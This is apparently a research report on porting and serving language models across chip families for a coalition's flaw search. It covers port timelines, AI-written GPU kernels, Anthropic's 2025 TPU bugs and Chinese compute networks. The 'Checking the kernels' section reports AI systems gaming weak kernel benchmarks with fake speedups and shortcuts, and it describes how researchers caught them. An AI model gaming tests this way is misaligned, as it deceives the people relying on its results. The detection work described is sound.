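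Testing whether a ported model still finds flaws as well as it did before requires many known flaws. If the model finds half of them on the original chips and a faulty port finds only 40%, the coalition needs nearly 400 known flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The tests can run in parallel and might take only a day. Finding the cause of a bad result can take much longer, as it did with the TensorRT-LLM fault.

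A correct port may still be very slow, and shared tools help least with the tuning needed to speed it up. Basile and colleagues point out that many PyTorch models use attention heads of size 64, while current TPUs are most efficient at 128 or 256. They suggest changing the model, but a coalition that has to use a finished model would need to retrain it. TPUs also lose time when the length of the text changes, because the compiler may have to generate new code. Google's engineers were still working on this problem in April 2026.

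### How long ports have taken

Few developers publish how long a port took or how many people worked on it. The best records come from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX tests, which track the same model on the same chip over time. The table gives the increase in tokens per second per chip.

| Model | Chip | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AMD MI355X | 26 days | 110 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nvidia B300 | under a week | 3 times |
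| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nvidia B200 | six weeks | 1.7 times |
| Qwen3.5 397B | AMD MI355X | three months | up to 19 times |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro ran on AMD's chips from the start, but each user got only one or two tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that throughput rose from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens a second per GPU after AMD's engineers made 31 sets of improvements. The engineers mostly replaced PyTorch's slow general-purpose routines with specialized kernels. According to Shan and colleagues, the two biggest gains came from the first update and the switch to 4-bit weights a few days later. Some of the increase comes from testing larger batches, but a flaw search could also use larger batches.

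For the usable share, it makes sense to treat a port as working only once its speed is reasonable. On release day the model produced some output on AMD's MI355X, but the chip did less than 1% of the work it could do a month later. Setting AMD's a(t) to one that day would therefore be misleading.

Shan and colleagues mention "thousands of engineering hours" of tuning for V4 across all the chips they tested. Two thousand hours is about eight people working full time for six weeks. That is a small team, but its members must know both the model and the chip, and probably few people have that knowledge for any chip other than Nvidia's.

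Progress on AMD's chips also varies a lot between models. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports a gain of up to 19 times between February and May 2026. But in SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, a test with long agent sessions, Nvidia was over 20 times ahead on the same model and serving program at 90 tokens a second per user. The gap would be smaller for a search that doesn't need fast replies. On Kimi K3, AMD's chips running AMD's own serving program gave better value than Nvidia's GB300 at some speeds.

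TPU ports of large open models seem to take months. Google describes tuning Qwen3.5 397B for the TPUv7 between April and June 2026. SemiAnalysis published its first preview of TPUv7 results in September, about seven months after the first tests of the same model on AMD chips. Much of that time probably went into TorchTPU itself, so the next model should be faster to port. There seems to be no public, dated account of a comparable port to Trainium.

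### Support on release day

A growing number of open models run on several chip families from the day they are released. When OpenAI released its open models in August 2025, AMD published a guide to running them the same day. In June 2026, AMD had MiniMax-M3 working on the day it came out and claimed a lead over Nvidia's B200 and B300 within days. That comparison favors AMD, because its chips ran the model in 4 bits and Nvidia's ran it in 8. Still, AMD's quick results with MiniMax-M3 suggest that the trouble with V4 Pro came largely from its new design.

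Huawei's chips have improved the most. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) reported that developers found Huawei's CANN software unstable and poorly documented. Huawei had to send engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their training code from CUDA. Ríos and colleagues link to a Tom's Hardware report from the same year that DeepSeek had failed several times to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia for training, while using Ascend for inference.

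When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day. For V4, Shan and colleagues count Huawei's software stack as the second with proper support from day one, and DeepSeek has served part of its own traffic on Huawei's Ascend chips since then. TrendForce reports that the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon also supported V4 immediately, whereas support on chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months. According to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had the smaller V4-Flash running on more than eight chip designs on the day of release.

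Most of these claims come from the organisations that did the work, and "support" can mean as little as it did for AMD's first version of V4 Pro. Release-day support also takes more than a day of work. Chow and Chen, in the South China Morning Post, describe V4 as a collaboration between Huawei and DeepSeek, and Shan and colleagues say that DeepSeek designed the model partly for Ascend, so the engineers must have started well before the release. A coalition that first gets access to a model during an emergency wouldn't have that time to prepare.

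### Kernels written by AI

Some results suggest that AI systems can nearly write the missing kernels, which might cut the slowest part of many ports to hours. In KernelBench, the best-known test, a model must write faster kernels for 250 pieces of PyTorch code without changing the results. Meta's KernelEvolve system, which lets language models write, test and revise kernels, passed all 250. It also wrote correct versions of 160 standard PyTorch operations for each of three platforms, including Meta's own chip, and Meta says it cut development time from weeks to hours.

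On Nvidia's chips the kernels can also be fast. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning that keeps revising a kernel until it is correct and at least 5% faster than the version PyTorch's compiler produces. According to *NKI-Agent* (2026), the model's kernels were faster than the compiler's on 92–100% of KernelBench tasks.

Language models have more trouble writing kernels for other chips, partly because their training data includes less code for them. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven language models on 285 tasks for GPUs, Huawei's Ascend and Google's TPUs, and found large differences between platforms. Prompts tailored to the type of kernel helped considerably on Ascend and TPUs, so some of the weakness there probably came from limited training data. Meta likewise gives KernelEvolve information about Meta's own chips, which public training data doesn't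 cover. For Trainium, *NKI-Agent* describes fine-tuning on 6,000 tasks and adding tools to compile and check each kernel, since methods built for CUDA don't handle Trainium's separate engines.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether these skills transfer. AI systems had 30 minutes per operation to write Triton kernels for the same 110 PyTorch operations on chips from six makers. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed tests with many combinations of shapes, number formats and memory layouts. The table shows results for two of the systems, Claude Code (a general coding agent) using Opus 4.6 and AutoKernel (a specialised agent) using GLM-5.0. Speed is relative to the existing routine on the same platform.

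| Platform | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AutoKernel: correct | AutoKernel: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Platform A (anonymous) | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Platform B (anonymous) | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

Each speed covers only the operations that the system got right, so the two speed columns aren't directly comparable. The stronger system is about as accurate on the other chips as on Nvidia's, although its kernels are very slow on Platform A. Some failures had little to do with the AI. On Iluvatar's chips, for example, the compiler sometimes hung or crashed.

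Cost is hardly an obstacle. Claude Code needed 9 hours in total on Nvidia, and 18 hours and 173 million tokens on Platform A. Zang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on 15 billion tokens overall, so at that average price the work on Platform A would cost about $230. A coalition could also run the operations in parallel and use newer, stronger models.

But the operations that matter most for serving a language model are harder. Zang and colleagues also tested 50 specialised operations from vLLM, on Nvidia only. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 68% right, and 13 of the 50 failed with every combination of general agent (Claude Code or OpenCode) and model (Opus 4.6 or GLM-5.0). These 13 included forms of attention, multiplication of compressed weights and the routines that send tokens to specialised parts of a model. V4 Pro relies on all these types of operation. A port that lacks any one of them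 either doesn't run or falls back on a slow substitute.

### Checking the kernels

In *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), 30 of 32 faulty kernels didn't compile, which wastes time but does no other harm. The other two failed or gave wrong numbers when they ran, partly because of mistakes that appeared only with large inputs.

Standard benchmarks are bad at catching such mistakes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) explains that KernelBench checks each kernel on five random inputs of a single shape, so a kernel can pass and still fail on a longer text. AI systems also learn to exploit weak tests. *LARK* (2026) reports kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The perfect score that Meta's system got on KernelBench is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though Meta also uses the system in production.

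To detect one form of cheating, Zang and colleagues ran each program normally, then ran it again with its kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the answer stayed the same, the program hadn't really used the kernel. With this and other checks, they caught 43 attempted shortcuts among the simpler systems.

Better tests for single kernels seem to take fairly little effort. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* tested kernels on random shapes and compared the results with a high-precision calculation. This caught all nine kernels with planted bugs, including an attention kernel with a missing scaling factor, and passed all 15 correct ones. The sample was small, and the bugs were of known types. Mathematical proof would be more reliable, but *LARK* notes that one recent tool can prove two kernels equivalent only in simple cases, where each thread produces one output.

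Correct kernels can still cause problems in a full model. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that 28% of the best model's kernels increased peak memory use, which would leave less memory for the long contexts of a flaw search. The speed of a typical kernel is also a poor guide to the speed of the whole model. To address this, *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) takes tasks from real traffic and weights each kernel by its share of the running time.

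The claim that AI will soon make porting cheap is therefore about half right. AI systems can already write most ordinary kernels in hours for very little money, and they will probably solve more of the difficult ones within a year. But the coalition would still have to split the model across chips, find faults that appear only when the parts run together, and test the result against known flaws. AI can speed up this work too, but for a new design, cutting it from several weeks to one week seems more realistic than cutting it to one day.

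### Values for a(t)

The right value of a(t) depends more on the model and the help available than on who made the chip. The ranges below are rough judgements for a model that doesn't yet run on the chip family, with time measured from when engineers receive the weights and code.

| Starting point | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar design that the family's serving software already covers | 0.5–0.9 | 0.8–0.95 | 0.9–1.0 |
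| New design, with help from the chipmaker's engineers | 0–0.1 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.9–1.0 |
| New design that depends on its owner's private software, with little outside help | 0 | 0–0.3 | 0.5–0.9 |

The first row is based on AMD's release-day ports and the model families that SGLang already runs on TPUs. Its range starts at 0.5 because a day is barely enough to test a port properly, and older chips may lack the memory or number format a model needs. The second row is based on V4 Pro on the MI355X, which was nearly useless on the first day and reasonably fast after 26 days. That row may be too optimistic for TPUs, where tuning an open model took about three months with Google's own engineers.

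The last row has the weakest evidence, because owners of closed models don't publish how long a port takes. It may also matter most, since the strongest models are closed. A closed model may depend on many private kernels, and its owner may not want to show them to a chipmaker's engineers. At two to eight weeks per kernel, a small team without AI help could easily need most of a year to port them.

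A model that already runs on Nvidia chips still can't use all of Nvidia's compute. If it runs on Hopper and Blackwell, as V4 Pro did according to NVIDIA, it can use about 94%, but if it needs Blackwell, it can use only 56%. The difference is a quarter of the world's nominal compute, more than all of Google's TPUs provide.

The values after a year are also less reliable than they look. The number of chips in a family can double in that time, and most of the new ones may belong to a generation that needs new kernels. Software updates can break ports unless someone keeps testing them. SemiAnalysis criticises AMD for gaps in its automated tests, including a complete lack of the nightly tests that Nvidia runs for inference with its network cards on Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers.

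Preparation can raise the first-day values more than anything a coalition does later. Anthropic already serves its models on three chip families, so a(t) for those models should start close to one on all three. Another developer could get the same result by porting and testing its model in advance, which would take a small team of engineers and some borrowed chips.

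## Operating records: serving one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic has served its language model, Claude, to paying customers on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs at the same time since at least 2025. Users don't choose the chip and normally can't tell which kind produced an answer. A coalition running independent copies of a model would need much the same arrangement.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a failure of this arrangement. Anthropic holds its versions of Claude to what it calls strict equivalence standards, but some users got worse answers than others in August and early September 2025. Complaints began in early August but were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, and it eventually found three separate faults with overlapping effects.

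| Fault | Source of the fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Routing software | 5 August | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | 30–44 |
| Stray characters and broken code | Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest token dropped | Bug in the TPU compiler | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–18 |

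The best-known number from the episode, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted in the worst hour, came from a routing error unrelated to differences between chips. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle a million tokens of context, and from 5 August its routing software mistakenly sent them 0.8% of ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how the software spread requests over servers made the error much more common, and it peaked on 31 August.

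A search for flaws would still have suffered because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. An agent sends many messages while it searches a file, so sticky routing could have spoiled the search of some files almost completely and left the rest unaffected.

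The second fault was specific to TPUs. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers behind its own API, the interface customers' programs use to access Claude. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. English answers could contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. These symptoms are fairly easy to recognise, and Anthropic has since added automatic tests for unexpected characters.

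### How a workaround hid a compiler bug

The compiler bug was much harder to find. To produce each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. Before the draw, Anthropic's software keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, for example, 0.99. Each copy of the model runs on tens of TPUs or more, and the probabilities are on different chips, so the chips have to work together to sort them.

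In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, when the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround, and by August 2025 they had traced the problem to a difference in rounding. Claude's code calculates the probabilities in bf16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively in fp32, a more precise 32-bit format. By default, the XLA compiler may switch some operations to fp32 to save time. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could therefore be using different numbers.

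As a simplified example of how a token can disappear, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010. One operation works in fp32 and calculates the highest probability as 0.4010. The next operation should keep every token that reaches this value, but it uses probabilities in bf16, which rounds 0.4010 to about 0.4004. The software then discards the most likely token because its rounded probability is below 0.4010.

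On 26 August, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch. The engineers also removed the December workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. This operation is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens it picks, but at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

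The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, so Anthropic reversed the change for that model on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It then switched to an exact version of the operation and moved some other calculations to fp32, which slightly reduced speed.

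### The cost of equivalence testing

Anthropic's tests missed these faults. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, engineers made spot checks, and each change went to a small group of users first. Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely moved, and the scores were also noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed from one platform to another.

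Rare faults are hard to detect from a model's final answers. Suppose a model finds half of a set of known flaws, and a fault halves that rate on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the overall rate falls from 50% to 46%. Using the same kind of test as for a faulty port, the coalition would need about 2,400 known flaws for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the rate falls only to 49.8%, and the coalition would need nearly a million known flaws.

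In this example, the rarer fault would make the search miss only 0.4% of the flaws it would otherwise find, so failing to detect the fault would do little harm on average. A fault concentrated in one kind of file or one batch size is more dangerous, because the search could miss a whole class of flaws while its average result still looked good.

Comparing the probabilities themselves is far more efficient. Engineers can feed the same text to the model on two chip families and compare the probabilities at every token, so a text of 10,000 tokens gives 10,000 comparisons. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. A unit test could have compared approximate top-k with the exact version, but it might well have passed, because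 the fault depended on the batch size and the operations around it. A reliable test has to run the full program under the same load as in actual use, on every chip family, after every change.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many staff or chips its testing requires. Going by the dates, the two TPU faults lasted between 8 and 18 days, which would be 38% to 86% of a three-week search. If TPUs had handled a fifth of the files, the coalition could repeat that fifth on other chips, provided it had recorded which chip searched which file. Searching some files twice on different chip families would help reveal such a fault earlier.

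InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, a competitor, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth the slower development and the trouble for customers. For a company that operates all year, it probably is. Even if a fault disabled every TPU for 18 days, the company would lose only 5% of its TPU capacity for the year. A three-week effort would lose most of its TPU time to the same fault, so it might do better to leave out a chip family that has only just received a new version of the software.

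### A fourth chip family

Anthropic has since added AMD's chips. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already using the MI355X in July 2026. The 2-gigawatt deal is for the newer MI450, and the first gigawatt isn't due until the first half of 2027.

Anthropic credits much of the porting work to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it used to search for software flaws. According to Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026), Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels and had prompt processing for one model running on the MI355X in about three days. Anthropic says such work previously took up to 12 months.

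Such figures are rare for closed models, but this one comes from the company that sells Mythos Preview. It also covers only prefill, and an agent searching for flaws may spend most of its time in decode. Still, half of the port took only three days, so the range of 0–0.3 for a(t) after a month, estimated for closed models that depend on private software, looks too low for a developer whose own model can write kernels this well. The developer could also use the model for the port immediately, since it already runs on other chips.

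In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* quotes Anthropic's claim that it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool". Its software works across all four chip families and sends each job to the chips that handle it most productively. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years and significant money building this software.

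Anthropic was writing for investors when it called this "fungible", and the word somewhat overstates how interchangeable the chips are. A pool can take on every kind of job even if no single chip in it can. Sorting jobs by chip also lets a coalition with several kinds of work get more out of a mixed fleet than a coalition with only one kind could. Suppose one chip can do either 120 prefill jobs or 80 decode jobs an hour, and another can do 80 prefill or 120 decode. With both kinds of work available, each chip does what it is best at, and together they complete 240 jobs an hour. With only decode work, they complete 200, or 17% fewer.

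The prospectus doesn't give each chip family's share of the compute, either as a percentage or in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Outsiders have to estimate it from individual data center sites. Epoch AI estimates that the Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and thinks Anthropic probably also uses a second Amazon site in Mississippi. These estimates predate most of Anthropic's AMD chips and the large Nvidia contracts it signed in 2026, so they are a poor guide to its current mix of chips.

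There is also little public evidence about how Anthropic trains its models across these chips. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or $2.4 billion of $8.9 billion. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted in Mint, says that switching between chip platforms is still difficult, particularly for training. In an emergency, Anthropic could stop its experiments and use their chips to run copies of Claude. Most of those chips probably belong to families that already serve Claude, in which case few would need a new port.

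### Chips that other developers use

Other developers have announced many deals with chipmakers, but far fewer chips are known to be running their models.

| Developer | Chip families in use | Announced or in testing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia, AMD MI355X | AMD MI450 | Anthropic's prospectus; Anthropic; James |
| OpenAI | Nvidia; Cerebras for one small model | AMD MI450, Trainium, TPU, its own chips | OpenAI's announcements; Epoch AI; Downing; Mint |
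| Google | TPU; Nvidia in customers' own data centres | | Google's technical reports and announcements |
| Meta | Nvidia, AMD, TPU | | Statements by Meta and AMD; Epoch AI; Downing |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | | Its own statements |

OpenAI has the widest gap between its plans and its known operations. It rents its Nvidia chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. In October 2025, it agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. According to Downing, it was testing AMD's Helios racks in November 2026. OpenAI also agreed in February 2026 to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Mint reports that it intends to buy Google's chips, but the final terms aren't known. OpenAI's own chips have started shipping, but they may not be serving customers yet.

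Cerebras, which makes chips about the size of a dinner plate, is a clearer exception to OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia. Since February 2026, OpenAI has used Cerebras chips to serve GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small model for fast coding. This doesn't show that OpenAI's largest models run on them.

OpenAI's models can also run on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. AMD announced in 2024 that Microsoft was serving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the MI300X through its Azure cloud. These models were therefore running on AMD chips two years before OpenAI's own large AMD order was due. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's service could use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's entire fleet, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of the service runs on AMD chips.

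Google trains Gemini on TPUs, according to its technical reports, and mostly serves it on TPUs too. In 2025 it began to offer Gemini on Nvidia's Blackwell chips for customers who want to keep the model in their own data centres. Google must therefore have a version that works on Nvidia chips, the largest chip family in the world, and a coalition could in principle run it. But a product for individual customers is weak evidence that the newest Gemini would run well on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

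Meta trained Llama 3 405B on Nvidia H100s and served it on AMD chips. At an AMD event in October 2024, a Meta engineer said that all live traffic for the model ran on AMD's MI300X, whose large memory suited it. Moving the finished weights to AMD chips was evidently practical, even though Meta had trained the model only on Nvidia's. The statement is two years old and covers a single model, so Meta's current models may run on a different mix. Downing also reports that Meta uses TPUs in production, which at Meta could mean recommending posts and choosing ads as well as running language models.

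### Capacity rented from competitors

Developers also run their models on competitors' chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) puts the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic expected to have the capacity within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and xAI kept its own models on another site, Colossus 2.

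The deal avoided most of the difficulties of mixed hardware, so a coalition may not be able to borrow chips this quickly. The H100, H200 and GB200 chips that xAI lists at Colossus 1 all belong to a family that Claude already ran on. Anthropic planned to use them to serve its Pro and Max subscribers, a task it could divide among independent copies of the model. It also took over the entire site, so the two companies didn't have to share a cluster.

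The arrangement has grown since then. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion. Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which both companies expect in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. A coalition that counts these chips as Anthropic's could therefore lose them within a few months for purely commercial reasons.

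Epoch AI reports that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and has signed a $10 billion cloud deal with Meta. These deals show that competition doesn't stop developers from renting chips to each other. They are weaker evidence about what the companies would do for a common defence, especially if each needed its own chips at the same time.

Some of the largest contracts also cover chips that nobody has installed. Converge Digest reports that Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts, but that the target for the end of 2026 is just under 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3. An emergency effort that year could have counted on at most about a fifth of the 5 gigawatts.

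### The chips behind Glasswing and Daybreak

Two defensive programmes already use models of this kind. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected companies and maintainers of widely used software access to Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Through Daybreak, OpenAI offers defenders access to its models for similar work. In both programmes, the participants bring software and staff, while the developer and its cloud partners supply the chips, so neither is a pool of compute in which coalition members lend their chips.

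Anthropic lets Glasswing participants use Mythos Preview through its own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Amazon has Trainium and Nvidia chips, and Google has TPUs and Nvidia chips. Anthropic's capacity at Microsoft consists of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware, but the contract's term began only in November 2026, so earlier requests through Foundry may have run elsewhere.

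Knowing which cloud serves a model isn't enough to tell which chip runs it. In 2025, the two TPU faults affected Anthropic's own API but neither Bedrock nor Vertex AI, even though Google makes the TPU and runs Vertex AI. Either Vertex AI served the affected models on other chips, or it hadn't received the faulty changes.

If Mythos Preview runs on all four of Anthropic's chip families, Glasswing could in principle expand to chips that make up 96% of nominal compute. Without AMD, the limit would be about 90%. Anthropic's general standards make it likely that the model runs on the other three families, but there seems to be no public list of the chips it runs on. The AMD port is recent, and its best-documented part is prompt processing for one model.

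The cloud companies already offer Claude through their own services, which Epoch AI estimates used about 10% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Expanding these services would take more chips and testing, though much less engineering than a first port. But the companies might not want to expand them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as selling it compute and reselling Claude. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first.

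Daybreak probably depends much more on Nvidia. OpenAI's models are also available from its cloud partners, but the only chips known to serve its strongest models at scale are Nvidia's. That limits the programme to about 66% of nominal compute, or 72% if the models also run on AMD's chips. OpenAI has a larger fleet than Anthropic, so the restriction may hardly matter while Daybreak uses only OpenAI's own capacity. It would matter if Google or Amazon offered to lend chips, because OpenAI would have to finish and test a version of its models for TPUs or Trainium before it could use them.

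## Public programmes that tried to pool mixed hardware

Governments have come closer than Anthropic or OpenAI to pooling chips from many owners. China has been working on a national pool since 2022. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, public research programmes give scientists access to supercomputers with chips from different makers.

### China's first network

The Chinese government unveiled the China Computing Net (C2NET) in May 2022, and data centres in three provinces joined about a year later. South China Morning Post's *China's national computing power network accepts first provinces* reports that the network then coordinated more than 3 exaflops, or 3 quintillion operations a second. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the computing power of about 3,000 H100s. Peng Cheng Laboratory leads the project, and its director, Gao Wen, expected compute to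 become a utility like electricity that people could pay for and use wherever it came from.

C2NET's users had to choose which kind of chip to use. Developers can submit jobs to C2NET through a platform called OpenI, which hosts job templates. Each template names one kind of accelerator and a matching software image (a package with the framework and the chip maker's libraries).

| Chip | Software image |
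|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | PyTorch 2.1 with CUDA 11.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | MindSpore 2.2 with CANN 7 |
| Hygon DCU | PyTorch 2.1 with DTK 23.10 |
| Iluvatar BI-V100 | PyTorch 1.13 with CoreX 3.1 |
| Cambricon MLU290 | Cambricon's version of PyTorch |
| Enflame T20 | Enflame's own image |

The training templates all use the same exercise, in which a small model learns to recognise handwritten digits, but the Nvidia, Ascend, Iluvatar and Enflame templates each point to a different script. In OpenI's list of task types, even the folder for the user's code differs between Nvidia and Ascend machines.

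These templates are single-chip examples that a user uploaded, so they don't rule out larger jobs across several chip families. But each has only one field for chip type, so a developer who asked for more chips would presumably have got more of the same type.

### The 2025 plan to sell spare capacity

China's industry ministry and three state telecoms companies wanted to connect the country's data centres and sell their spare capacity through a state-run cloud, according to a July 2025 Reuters report carried by Malay Mail. State investment in data centres had risen from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres, but four of Reuters' sources estimated that only 20–30% of the capacity was in use.

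Industry sources and policy advisers told Reuters that this would not be easy. One reason was that many centres use different chips, some from Nvidia and some from Chinese makers such as Huawei, and their hardware and software are hard to combine in one service. Chen Yili, of a think tank affiliated with the ministry, was more optimistic. He expected that users would only have to specify how much compute and network capacity they needed, and would not have to consider the underlying chips.

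Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* calls it impossible to join Nvidia's and Huawei's chips in one seamless cloud, and suggests that the ministry may have to let customers choose their hardware. "Impossible" is too strong, because Anthropic already hides the choice of chip from its customers for models it has ported and tested itself. A public cloud could do the same for a fixed set of models, but not for every program a customer might bring.

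The ministry's own remedy is mostly standards and software. In May 2025 it issued an action plan for connecting the country's compute, *算力互联互通行动计划*. According to 刘, in *中国工信部解读缘何力推算力互联互通*, the ministry wanted to address low utilisation and the difficulty of coordinating different kinds of chips in different places. The plan has four main parts that bear on mixed hardware:

- a standard identifier for each block of public compute, which records its owner, location, type and specifications;
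- common interfaces, so that software can query and call on any provider's chips;
- standard packaging for AI applications, along with frameworks and libraries of operations for new kinds of chips;
- cluster software that lets 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different kinds train one model.

Identifiers and interfaces help a customer find and reserve chips, but they don't make a model run on them. The libraries could raise a(t) and the cluster software could raise k, but both require much more engineering than an identifier does.

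The ministry's short-term targets were modest. MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (February 2025) invited companies and research institutes to compete on 22 tasks. One was to manage at least five computing centres through a single system by 2026, and another was to build a shared pool that supports more than three types of chip. If officials considered these targets difficult, joining thousands of centres was probably still a long way off.

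### An 80% domestic network

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was discussing a larger plan. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров* says the country would spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years and have a single network by 2028. The talks were at an early stage and the details could change. According to Quartz, China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the facilities, and at least 80% of the hardware and software would have to come from Chinese suppliers.

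This rule would make the network less dependent on American exports but wouldn't necessarily make it more uniform. If Huawei supplied nearly all the domestic chips, most of the network would share one software stack. But The Insider also reports that nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a security review in May 2026, including chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads. A network that mixed chips from these makers could be harder to pool than one split between Nvidia and Huawei.

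The software for domestic chips also remains a problem. In 聯合新聞網's *陸官方力推算力網 市場訂單爆發、客戶買單意願高*, Shi Tianhui, co-founder of the software company Qingcheng Jizhi, calls Chinese chips hard to use and inefficient. He says open-source programs run on Nvidia's chips within days, while many buyers of domestic machines struggle to run anything efficiently. Shi's company sells software to fix this, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but the government seems to agree. People's Daily Online's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026) reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang wants domestic hardware and software to go from "usable" to "highly effective" as soon as possible.

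### What was running by late 2026

China has several overlapping networks, and the official figures for them measure different things. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration's trial platform could schedule 110 exaflops, or 7% of the 1,590 exaflops of AI compute in the whole country at the end of 2025. A separate platform run by the industry ministry had gathered 362 exaflops out of 2,592, or 14%, by the end of September 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). If both figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, the platforms cover the equivalent of roughly 110,000 and 370,000 H100s.

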